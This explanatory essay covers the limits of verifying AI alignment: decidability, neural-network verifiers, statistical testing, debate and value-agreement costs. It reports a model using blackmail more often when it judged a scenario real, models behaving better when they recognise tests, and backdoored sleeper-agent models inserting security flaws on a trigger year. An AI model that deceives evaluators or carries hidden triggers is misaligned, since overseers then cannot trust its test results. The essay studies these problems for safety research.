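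Most useful machines receive input as they run. For these, we can draw an arrow from each configuration to every configuration that some possible input could lead to, then check whether any path leads from the starting configuration to a harmful one. So for every real machine, whether it can reach a harmful configuration is decidable, as long as somebody has defined which configurations are harmful.

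Checking every configuration of a finite machine can take an infeasible amount of computation. A machine with only 400 bits (50 bytes) of memory can take up to 2.6 × 10^120 steps before it repeats itself, which exceeds Lloyd's limit on computation in the observable universe. With one megabyte, or eight million bits, the maximum is about 10^2,408,240 steps. Methods that exploit a program's structure can often avoid visiting every configuration, but not always.

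The obstacle to a complete check is almost entirely time. To check a machine that takes no input, the checker needs room for a copy of the machine and a counter of n more bits, so about 800 bits are enough for the 400-bit machine and two megabytes for the one-megabyte machine. Verifying a real machine therefore takes only finite memory, even though a complete check would take longer than is physically possible.

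Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that checking one computer takes a much bigger one, which needs a bigger one to check it, and so on without end. But the checker needs only about twice the memory of the computer it checks, and its program is a short loop that a person can verify by reading it, without running through all of the checker's configurations.

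### Exact and rounded arithmetic in transformers

Modern language models are transformers, neural networks that use attention to let each position in a text draw on information from other positions. Whether theorems about Turing machines apply to them depends on how precisely they calculate. Jorge Pérez and colleagues showed in 2019 that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if its numbers can have unlimited precision and it can run for any number of steps.

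In 2024 Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange studied transformer encoders that read a text and accept or reject it. They asked whether an algorithm could decide if a given encoder accepts at least one text, of any length. The corresponding safety question is whether any prompt makes a model produce harmful output. They proved that the encoder problem is undecidable for the idealised encoders that theorists usually study, which calculate without rounding. The problem is decidable for encoders that store each number in a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does, because rounding limits what attention can do. But for some kinds of these encoders, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the encoder's size.

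Chatbots also have a maximum input length, so a tester with enough time could find out whether a chatbot can produce harmful output by trying every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and room for a million of them, there are about 10^5,000,000 full-length prompts to try. If the model can also save files or rent extra servers, the tester has to count those as part of the machine, which gives it more configurations but still a finite number.

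### Systems designed for checking

CSER's reply suggests building only systems that people can verify, and Melo and colleagues propose a way to do this. They start with a finite set of simple models and operations, each proved to be aligned. Anything engineers build from these parts by approved steps is also aligned, and there are infinitely many such systems. Engineers never have to examine an arbitrary program, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

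They also require every system to stop after a limited number of steps. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always does, but a language model that runs in a loop as an agent may not, so they add a counter that forces it to stop. A program called the judge compares the system's output with the input before the output takes effect. If the judge rejects the output, the system replaces it with a harmless one.

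The guarantee depends on several assumptions, some of which Melo and colleagues acknowledge.

- The judge must be a program that correctly recognises aligned outputs. They call defining it the main practical difficulty, since it amounts to specifying human values in a form that a computer can apply.
- Every situation must have an acceptable substitute output. A household robot can usually just stop, but a hospital ventilator can't.
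- The judge must be able to recognise harm from the output in front of it. An agent that takes a thousand steps might do harm through a combination of outputs that look innocent one at a time.
- The approved steps must preserve alignment. It is clear that a program still stops if it consists of two parts that stop, but two harmless parts can be dangerous together.

They also claim that once a system is certain to stop, its other properties become decidable. This is true if its input has a maximum length, as it does in their main example, but not in general. For any program P and input x, we can build a system that receives a number k, simulates P on x for k steps, and does harm if P has stopped by then. This system stops for every k, but it does harm for some k if and only if P stops on x, so no algorithm can decide for every such system whether it is safe. Their proposal therefore needs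 a limit on the size of the input as well as on the running time.

### Finite machines of every size

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that restricting AI to finite machines doesn't remove the undecidability. He grants that an exhaustive search can settle whether one fixed finite machine is safe. But he argues that a self-modifying system needs a guarantee covering every finite machine it might become, and that no algorithm can provide that guarantee.

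His argument relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with some relations among them, such as a group of computers and a record of which pairs have a cable between them. Logicians can describe such structures with sentences like "every computer has a cable to some other computer". We can check one sentence against one structure by going through all the objects. But Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures.

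The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. For any Turing machine M, we can write a sentence that describes a complete record of a run that stops. The record is a grid with one row for each moment and one column for each square of the tape. The first row shows the start, each later row follows from the one before by M's rules, and in the last row M stops. Some finite structure matches this description exactly when M stops. So the sentence "this structure is not such a record" is true in all finite structures exactly when M never stops.

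This theorem does not show that alignment is undecidable for systems with bounded memory, because it covers finite structures of every size, with no maximum. With a fixed maximum size, only finitely many structures remain, and the question is decidable. Physics sets such a maximum for any machine that people or their AI systems could build, and engineers could set a much lower one.

Even with a fixed maximum size, there may be far too many cases to check. With 20 computers and one relation between them, each of the 400 ordered pairs either has the relation or doesn't, so there are 2^400 possible structures. Gumbau Mezquita is right that nobody could certify all possible hardware by checking each case. The obstacle is intractability, and a proof can sometimes avoid it by covering every size at once. If a robot's rule is to stop whenever any of its sensors detects a person, the same argument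 shows that it will stop with ten sensors or ten billion. Trakhtenbrot's theorem only shows that no single algorithm can decide, for every sentence, whether it holds at all finite sizes.

Gumbau Mezquita's second result is about single finite machines. Deciding whether an arbitrary program with n bits of memory ever does harm is PSPACE-hard, which means that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that an algorithm can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. So if some PSPACE problems have no polynomial-time solution, as most computer scientists believe, no checker can quickly give the right answer for every program.

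Gumbau Mezquita overstates this result in two ways. He writes that the same assumption rules out every method that takes less than exponential time, but it rules out only polynomial-time methods, and many growth rates lie between the two. He also describes the problem as demanding an impossible explosion of memory, but problems in PSPACE by definition need only polynomial memory, though the time they take may grow faster than any polynomial.

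He sums up the difficulty as a trilemma in which no checker can be sound (it never approves an unsafe system), complete (it approves every safe one) and tractable all at once. For safety, completeness is the obvious property to give up. A checker that is sound and tractable but incomplete will reject some safe systems, which is a real drawback but not a dangerous one. It becomes a serious problem only if the checker rejects every system that anyone would want to use.

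### Systems that rewrite themselves

The second half of Gumbau Mezquita's argument concerns self-modification, which he represents by a rule Φ that takes a program and produces its next version. His central theorem is that, for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether that program keeps its safety status, meaning that the program and its next version are both safe or both unsafe. He proves this by applying Rice's theorem, on the grounds that keeping the same status under Φ is a property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

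His version of the theorem doesn't cover the property "never does harm", because it assumes that a program that never produces output counts as unsafe. This is easy to fix, because Rice's theorem requires only that at least one program has the property and at least one lacks it.

A bigger problem is that his conclusion doesn't follow. He concludes that no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be safe, even when we know that the present one is. In his own example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ deletes every answer except the one for input 0. No program is safe after this change, so if we know that the present version is safe, we also know that the next one won't be. The question in his theorem is undecidable only because it also covers programs whose present status we don't know.

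A weaker conclusion holds for some other rules. Suppose the present version only prints the description of a calculation, and the next version runs that calculation and does harm if it finishes. The present version is safe, but predicting whether the next one is safe would mean solving the halting problem. So nobody can write a general program that predicts whether the next version will be safe for systems that may change themselves in any way.

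Gumbau Mezquita goes further and claims that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. But a household robot could learn a new cleaning route every day while a fixed outer program stops it whenever a person comes within reach. Its behaviour would keep changing, and the safety certificate would hold as long as the outer program stayed in place. He acknowledges elsewhere that restricting the permitted changes avoids his theorem, but he doesn't consider a system restricted in this way fully general. The claimed conflict between safety and generality therefore depends largely on defining generality as the freedom to make any change.

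The changes don't have to come from a short fixed list, either. Suppose a gatekeeper lets a new version run only after checking a proof that it is safe. If the first version is safe and every later version has a valid proof, then every version that runs is safe, and nobody has to predict the changes. Gumbau Mezquita objects that separate certificates never amount to a permanent one, and that a system that doesn't wait for the result will act while uncertified. The gatekeeper avoids both problems by making the system wait, provided that the system can't tamper with the gatekeeper. However, the system may get stuck with its present version because it can't find a proof that a better one is safe.

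A similar reply works against his argument that only another general AI could supervise a general AI, and that each supervisor would need a supervisor of its own, without end. If this were right, it would defeat proposals in which AI systems oversee one another. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A program of a few hundred lines, short enough for people to inspect directly, can check proofs that took a far more capable system to produce, and it doesn't need to modify itself. The hard part would be getting an AI to produce a proof about a system as complicated as itself.

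His last theorem concerns verifiers that test a system on finitely many inputs and approve it if all the outputs are correct. For any such verifier, he constructs a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on all others. This system is a more thorough version of Arvan's patient liar. The construction works only if the choice of inputs is predictable, so it does not apply to tests drawn at random after the system is finished. The theorem also does not cover verifiers that read the program. For example, anyone who reads CSER's one-line program can see, without running it, that it is harmless for every input.

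### Safety for a limited time

Checking that a system will never do harm is much harder than checking that it will do none in the next hour. In 2025 the computer scientist Aran Nayebi proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent, which a hacker may have altered, will remain safe over an unlimited horizon. Nayebi also proved that a randomised algorithm can certify safety in polynomial time, with a small chance of error, if the horizon is only polynomially long.

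The negative result is another reduction from the halting problem, and Nayebi extends it to machines more powerful than any computer. A device that could determine whether any ordinary program stops could also determine whether any ordinary agent is safe. But if agents could use the device too, they could run calculations whose outcome it could not determine, and checking them would require a stronger device. The same problem recurs at every further level. So if agents gain the same powers as the people who check them, no finite series of stronger devices makes unlimited safety decidable.

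The positive result is easier to understand, because an auditor can run an agent for a limited number of steps and look for violations. Nayebi has in mind horizons of a few thousand tokens, comparable to tests in which developers try to provoke a model into misbehaving. He also shows that an audit can reveal whether a violation occurred without disclosing anything about the model's internals or its users' data.

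A certificate of this kind has limited coverage. If an agent receives 1,000 bits of input during the audit period, there are 2^1,000 possible input histories, so the auditor has to sample them and may miss rare failures. Some harm also occurs only after the period ends, as when an agent orders equipment that it misuses a year later. To catch this, the auditor would have to count the order itself as a violation, which requires knowing what the equipment is for.

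Regular renewals could extend the protection without a proof of safety for all time. Each new period would need its own audit before it began, so the total work of auditing would grow with the time the system is in use. For an agent that acts among people, the auditor would also need a simulation realistic enough to show how the agent will behave outside it. An agent that can tell the simulation from the real world could behave well in every audit and badly afterwards.

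## How much does checking cost when every machine is finite?

An auditor can face too many possible inputs to check even when a system makes only one decision. Suppose a circuit of logic gates receives 300 yes-or-no inputs and counts as safe if no combination of them turns on a red light. Nobody can try all 2^300 combinations. Faster methods work for many circuits, but probably not for every one.

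### One bad input among 2^n

If the circuit is unsafe, anyone who knows a bad input can prove it quickly by running the circuit on that input. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer can be proved with short, quickly checkable evidence. Whether the circuit has a bad input is an NP question. Whether the circuit is safe is the opposite question, so it belongs to coNP, the class for which every "no" answer can be proved with such evidence. Nobody has found a kind of short, quickly checkable evidence that would prove every safe circuit safe.

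In 1971 Stephen Cook showed that a fast method for deciding whether a logical formula can be true would give a fast method for every problem in NP. An engineer can easily turn any formula into a circuit that switches on the light exactly when the formula is true. Checking circuits is therefore coNP-hard, which means a polynomial-time method for all circuits would solve every coNP problem in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

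The same is true of neural networks. Many consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a unit that computes ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3) outputs 1 when the condition "x1 is true, or x2 is false, or x3 is true" fails, and 0 when it holds. With one such unit for each condition in a formula, and two more per variable to detect values between 0 and 1, a small network can count the broken conditions. Checking whether any input brings the count to zero therefore also determines whether the formula can be true. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that checking is coNP-hard even for networks with a single layer of ReLU units and one output. Deeper networks remain hard to check even when every layer has only four units, according to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026).

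These theorems are about methods that must work for every network, so they don't set a minimum amount of computation for checking any particular one. Some networks are easy to check. The latest verification competition included 100 networks built from random formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools settled all of them, with a limit of about 100 seconds each. Trying every combination of 100 variables would have taken up to 1.3 × 10^30 attempts. But it is also easy to design a small circuit that is very hard to check, such as one that turns on the light only if its inputs are the two prime factors of a given 2,048-bit number. Finding that bad input would mean breaking the kind of key that protects many websites.

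### What verifiers can prove today

The best tools handle whole ranges of inputs at once. For example, suppose a network takes one input x between 0 and 2 and outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which must never exceed 1.5. The first term is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so the output is at most 2. That bound is too loose to prove the limit, so the tool splits the range of x into pieces.

- For x between 0 and 1, the first term is at most 1, so the output is at most 1.
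- For x between 1 and 1.5, the first term is at most 1.5, so the output is at most 1.5.
- For x between 1.5 and 2, the first term is at most 2 and the second at least 0.5, so the output is again at most 1.5.

Three short calculations cover infinitely many inputs. Larger networks can need far more pieces, and in the worst case each additional unit doubles the number.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 such tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found an input that violates it in the other 1,182.

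| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings | 13,000 | The advice meets a stated condition throughout a range of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when some or all pixels change slightly | 18 of 18, all proofs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 of its range | 123 of 200, all proofs |
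| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 905,000 to 1.8 million | The label stays the same when pixels change by a set amount | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

Kimi K2, a language model that Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many as VGG-16, the largest of these networks. Several leading companies don't publish the size of their models. The transformers in the competition are about 13 million times smaller than Kimi K2, and the winner still couldn't settle 77 of the 200 questions about them. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the designers of that test had removed the cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof could easily have gone unnoticed. ACT also received ten penalties elsewhere for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

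The properties are also much simpler than "never does harm". The test closest to alignment uses small classifiers that could screen messages to a chatbot. One recognises when a user asks whether the chatbot is human, and another deals with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the tool then checks a box of lists that contains a sentence and its paraphrases. The winning tool proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and found violations of the other 662. Some of the violations may not correspond to any real sentence, and the proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

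Ladner and Althoff (2026) acknowledge in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale to complete language models. They study the simplified networks that researchers substitute for parts of a model to interpret it, and prove limits on how far a substitute can differ from the original when words are replaced with synonyms. They do this separately for each layer of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Even when a substitute was specially trained, they could guarantee for only two or three of its 20 most active features that the feature would stay in the top 20. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives guarantees about attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, using five samples of text.

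Faster computers alone won't close this gap. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a checker that sees only a model's outputs may have to try all of the astronomically many prompts. To do better, the checker needs a set of inputs with structure that a proof can use, such as all prompts that match a certain pattern.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier trained this way that correctly classifies 57.2% of ordinary test images and is provably robust on 35.5%. Networks trained without this goal correctly classify more than 95% of the same kind of images.

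Two researchers built the competition's runner-up tool in two months by having an AI system, Claude Code, write the program. It settled 3,108 questions. Verifiers may therefore soon take much less work to build, but people will need a reason to trust them. In the long term, the organisers want to require tools to produce proofs that other programs can check.

### Three billion tests without a failure

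Testing works on networks of any size, but it can only support claims about probability. The household robot's technician needed ln(1/δ)/ε tests without a mistake because a system that fails each test independently with probability ε has a (1 − ε)^n chance of passing n tests in a row. For small ε, that chance is about e^(−εn), which falls to δ when n reaches ln(1/δ)/ε. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so a tester who sees no failures in n tests can be 95% confident that the system's failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 tests, the limit on the failure rate is about 1%.

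To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion cases, a tester needs three billion tests without a failure. At a thousand tests a second, this takes 35 days. If one test fails, she needs about 4.7 billion tests in total, with no other failures.

Running the tests may be practical, but the tester also has to recognise failures. A person judging one output a minute without stopping would need about 5,700 years. The tester therefore needs an automatic judge, and if that judge always misses some kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal it.

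A failure rate of one in a billion is not very strict for a popular chatbot. In July 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day, so at that rate it would fail two or three times a day. Aviation regulators use a similar figure, one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Three billion hours of testing is about 340,000 years, and Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in 1993 that testing could not establish such reliability for software.

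### Models that recognise tests

The rule of three assumes that the tests come from the same mix of situations as real use and that the system behaves the same way in both. Recent models often recognise when they are being tested, which casts doubt on the second assumption.

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and others from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

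Recognising a test also seems to change what models do. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was in a test. This is only a correlation. Later that year, Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that recognising a test is partly what causes the better behaviour.

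In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* said that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often than before. That month, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had often seen Claude Opus 4.6 remark that it was being tested, and so expected to learn little about the model's alignment without much more work.

Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share r of n tests. Only the other (1 − r)n tests provide evidence, so the rule of three's limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/((1 − r)n). If r is 0.9, three billion successful tests support a limit of only one in 100 million. If r is 1, they support no limit. Testers can reduce r by replaying real conversations, but this doesn't cover situations that have never occurred.

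### Infinitely many rules that fit the same tests

Arvan makes the same point about power in his essay for Scientific American. No language model has had power over humanity, so researchers can only simulate that situation and hope that the results carry over. He calls alignment "a fool's errand", arguing that infinitely many misaligned goals fit any record of good behaviour. Studying a model's internals doesn't help, he argues, because researchers can observe them in only a tiny share of possible situations.

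His argument is a version of an old problem about induction. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman defined "grue" to describe things that are green if first examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so we can't tell from the observations alone what colour to expect of new emeralds we examine after that date.

In the forum debate about Arvan's argument, one participant applies this to gravity. All our evidence about gravity also fits infinitely many theories in which it stops working in some future year. We reject these theories because a law without exceptions is simpler. The participant doubts that we can do the same for language models, because training can produce complicated rules that nobody intended.

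Infinitely many alternatives can still have a small total probability, so their number is not a problem in itself. Suppose we give a probability of 1/2 to the rule that a model always tells the truth, 1/4 to the rule that it starts lying on day 1, 1/8 to the rule that it starts on day 2, 1/16 to day 3, and so on. After ten honest days, the lying rules that remain have a total initial probability of 1/2,048, compared with 1/2 for the honest rule, so the probability that the model will ever lie has fallen to 1 in 1,025.

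But suppose the only alternative to the honest rule is to lie after gaining power, and each rule starts with a probability of 1/2. Both rules predict honest behaviour until the model has power, so the probability of the lying rule stays at 1/2 however many tests the model passes before then. Arvan is right about this case, and any confidence in the honest rule has to come from something other than these tests.

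One possible source is simplicity, since training tends to favour simple functions. But a rule that is simple to state in English may not be simple for a network to represent. "Do whatever gets approval" is also a short rule, and it fits the training data at least as well as honesty does.

Knowing how a system works is a better source of confidence than testing. We trust a bridge partly because it hasn't fallen down, but also because engineers understand steel. One example from the forum debate is Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects any ordinary program that might misuse memory in certain ways, so programmers don't need to test for those errors.

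Nobody understands trained networks that well, but some evidence suggests that looking inside them can help. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to follow a rule much like Arvan's. The models wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A few months later, Anthropic found that a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave.

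This result contradicts Arvan's claim that no research could reveal such a rule before it takes effect. A network with fixed weights has no clock, so only its input can change its behaviour, and whatever makes it respond to that input must already be in its weights. However, the researchers had planted this rule themselves, so they knew what to look for. A model might also not work out that lying would serve its goals until it had the chance to lie, in which case there would be no stored plan to find.

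Arvan proposes controlling AI systems the way we control people, through policing, military force and social incentives. But this also relies on induction, because infinitely many rules fit any person's past response to punishment. If his argument ruled out all justified confidence in machines, it would also rule out confidence in deterrence.

### Estimating failures that nobody has seen

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded, is looking for ways to estimate how likely a failure is without waiting for it to happen. Its paper *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that when failures are rare enough, ordinary sampling almost always finds none, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

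Suppose a robot has 30 sensors, each of which is on half the time, independently of the others, and it fails only when all 30 are on. Its failure rate is 1/2^30, or about one in a billion. A tester who suspects the cause can turn each sensor on 90% of the time instead, so that the robot fails in 4.2% of tests. She then counts each failure as 2.2 × 10^-8 of a failure, because that combination is much rarer in real use. This method, called importance sampling, gives a good estimate after a few thousand tests. Someone who can read the robot's program can calculate the failure rate without any tests, by raising 1/2 to the 30th power.

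ARC compared importance sampling with methods based on the model's structure, using small transformers with one to four layers. A "failure" meant that the model predicted a particular next token. The researchers ran each model on about four billion inputs to find the true probabilities, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs. One structural method split the model's internal activity into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, which produced about four billion artificial cases. This works well only if the two parts are nearly independent. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, but the structural methods also did better than ordinary sampling.

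Importance sampling has to find inputs that come close to causing a failure. That may be impossible if a model misbehaves only when its prompt contains the prime factors of a 2,048-bit number. Someone who understood the model's structure could still notice the part that checks for those factors. This is the main reason to keep working on structural methods, which are still at an early stage. In January 2026 ARC published a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each as a challenge, because its researchers couldn't yet fully explain some networks even that small.

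Another method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common steps, whose probabilities a tester can estimate separately. If nine steps each happen one time in ten, given that the previous step has happened, the whole chain has a probability of one in a billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses this idea for probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9. For all these methods, the tester still needs to know which inputs the model will receive in real use, and how often.

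### A judge with two debaters

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another way to avoid checking everything. Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge, who has to settle only their last and smallest disagreement. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with only polynomial time can decide any question in PSPACE.

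Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are arguing about the earlier machine with 400 bits of memory. Alice claims that it will be in a certain configuration after 2^400 steps, and she must also state its configuration halfway through. If her claim is false, at least one half of her account contains an error, and Bob points to a half that does. They then divide that half in the same way. After 400 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check by hand. Alice's statements take up about 20 kilobytes in total.

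But to make these statements, Alice has to know what the machine will do after 2^399 steps, and no physical computer could find this out by running the machine. The theorem makes the judge's work easy by assuming the debaters have unlimited computation. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras removed this assumption in a version called doubly-efficient debate. An honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent who uses exponentially more. But this version covers fewer questions, and the debater has to write out the complete argument. For a computer program, this would mean documenting why every part works, even though the judge will check only a few details.

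If debaters don't write everything out, a dishonest one can hide an error where nobody can find it. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a 600-digit number is prime. She splits this into 1,000 smaller claims, each that the number has no factor in a certain range. Bob can run a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, but not what its factors are. He knows at least one of her smaller claims is false but can't tell which, so he will probably challenge a true one and lose. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it has also come up in experiments with human debaters.

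*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob only has to estimate the probability that each claim is true, rather than find the error. Alice then has to choose one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low. Suppose exactly one of her 1,000 ranges contains a factor, and Bob gives each claim a 99.9% chance of being true. If Alice doesn't know the factor either, she can't reliably find a mistake in his estimates. Together, the estimates imply that about one claim is false, which is enough to defeat her argument.

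The disadvantage is that some correct arguments also fail. If the number really were prime, the same 1,000 claims would all be true, but lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99.9% would still overturn the conclusion. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that she can win with such an argument. Unstable arguments make the method less useful but not less safe, because they also prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice even if her argument is unstable, using about as much computation as she does.

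These proofs cover only questions where both a "yes" and a "no" would have a proof that could be checked with the help of human judgement. This class is probably much smaller than PSPACE. The proofs also assume that people answer the smallest questions correctly and that training finds the best strategies. The July 2026 version of the main theorem corrects an error in how an earlier version defined stability. Debate also checks only the answers that systems give. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters could argue honestly and still reveal information they should have kept private.

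Experiments have so far tested simpler forms of debate, with mixed results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60% to 88%, and that of weaker language models acting as judges from 48% to 76%. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks that year. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but on other tasks, such as mathematics and programming, it was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone.

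A more capable debater may also win by arguing better rather than by being right. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings, like those in chess, to measure how well weaker models could oversee stronger ones in four games. They estimated that with a gap of 400 points between the models, oversight would succeed only 51.7% of the time in debate and less than 14% of the time in the other three games.

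## How much communication does it take to agree on many values?

An assistant that can ask its employer what he wants doesn't have to store all his preferences, but every question takes time. If human values consist of an enormous number of unrelated items, the assistant might need a longer conversation than anybody could have. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) works out how much communication it takes to agree on many values and concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable even for agents with unlimited memory and computing power.

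### A model of agreement

Suppose a household robot, its owner and a technician have to judge how safe it is to mop the kitchen floor. In Nayebi's model, an objective is a function that scores every possible state of the kitchen from 0 to 1. Each of the three has only partial information about the state. The owner knows her child is at home, for example, and the robot has its sensor readings. Each works out what score to expect, tells the others, and revises the estimate after hearing theirs.

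There are N agents and M objectives, and each objective depends on which of D possible states is the real one. If E_i is the score that agent i expects, the agents have reached agreement when

Pr(|E_i − E_k| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

for every objective and every pair of agents i and k.

The agents may start with different beliefs. Nayebi measures the gap between two agents by their prior distance ν (nu). In the usual case, this is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each possibility. If the owner is 90% sure that the back door is shut and the robot is 60% sure, they differ by 0.3 on "shut" and by 0.3 on "open", so ν is 0.6.

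For most of his results, Nayebi assumes that the agents are honest, reason perfectly and receive every message intact. He argues that if agreement takes a lot of communication under these conditions, it can only be harder among real people and machines.

An important restriction of the model is that all the agents use the same scoring function. They can disagree about the state of the kitchen but not about what counts as safe. The model can represent a person's wishes only as facts, such as how much the owner minds a wet floor, which the robot can learn from her. But if she wants the floor mopped and her husband doesn't, everyone can agree on what each spouse wants and still not know whether to mop.

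### A minimum number of bits

Nayebi's most general theorem is a lower bound on communication. For some objectives and starting beliefs, any method of reaching agreement requires at least on the order of M·N²·log(1/ε) bits.

With five objectives, three agents and a tolerance of 0.01, this comes to 5 × 9 × 6.64, or about 300 bits, if we ignore constant factors. That is enough for 37 characters of text. But if each of 2^100 possible states has its own objective, the total is about 8 × 10^31 bits, which would take 2.4 trillion years to send at a trillion bits a second. In the conference talk *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) adds that a brain-computer interface would not get around the problem.

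*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an extended version of the paper, proves the bound using a case in which the agents have separate private information about every objective. In a simple example, each agent privately receives a random number between 0 and 1 for each objective, and the objective's score is the average of those numbers. To agree to within 0.01, the agents must share their approximate numbers, which takes about 6.6 bits per number. Nothing they learn about one objective helps with the next, so the total number of bits grows in proportion to M.

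The factor N² comes from adding up the bits for every pair of agents. This appears to overstate the communication needed, because all the agents could send their numbers to one agent, who would compute the average and send it back. For one objective and eight billion people, the formula with N² gives 4 × 10^20 bits. Collecting the numbers in one place takes about 5.3 × 10^10 bits, or 6.6 gigabytes, and sending everyone the average takes the same amount again. The formula's dependence on the number of objectives is less doubtful.

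### The number of possible states

A 2005 result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, as Nayebi restates it, shows that two agents who start with the same beliefs can agree on one objective after on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however many states are possible. With ε and δ both at 0.01, that is about a million messages, whether there are 1,024 states or 2^100.

The number of states doesn't matter because an agent can't predict which way the next message will move its estimate. If it could, it would already have changed the estimate. The estimate therefore follows a random walk between 0 and 1, with steps of about ε while the agents disagree. Such a walk typically reaches 0 or 1 after about 1/ε² steps.

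When the agents don't share starting beliefs, Nayebi proves a higher lower bound, on the order of M·N²·(Dν + log(1/ε)) bits, for a restricted class of methods. In these methods, the agents first make their beliefs about the states consistent with one another, then discuss the objective. Each bit of a message can change the relative odds of two states only by a limited factor. The agents' knowledge must also link all the states in a single chain.

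Nayebi also gives an upper bound, based on a method that he argues always reaches agreement. It takes on the order of M·N²·D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, even if each message says only "high", "medium" or "low". For five objectives, three agents, and ε and δ of 0.01, the formulas give these totals:

| Result | What it covers | 1,024 states | 2^100 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| General lower bound | Perfectly rational agents using any method | 300 bits | 300 bits |
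| Restricted lower bound, with ν = 1 | Perfectly rational agents who first reconcile their beliefs about the states, in limited steps | 46,000 bits | 5.7 × 10^31 bits |
| Upper bound | Perfectly rational agents using Nayebi's method | 2.7 × 10^13 messages | 5.7 × 10^31 messages |

Agreement can take little communication even when there are many states. If one agent knows which of 2^100 states is the true one and the others trust it completely, it can tell them with 100 yes-or-no answers, or 100 bits. The restricted class excludes such messages, because a trusted statement that the stove is off reduces the probability of every state in which it is on to zero. Nayebi considers the restriction mild, since real agents usually change their beliefs gradually.

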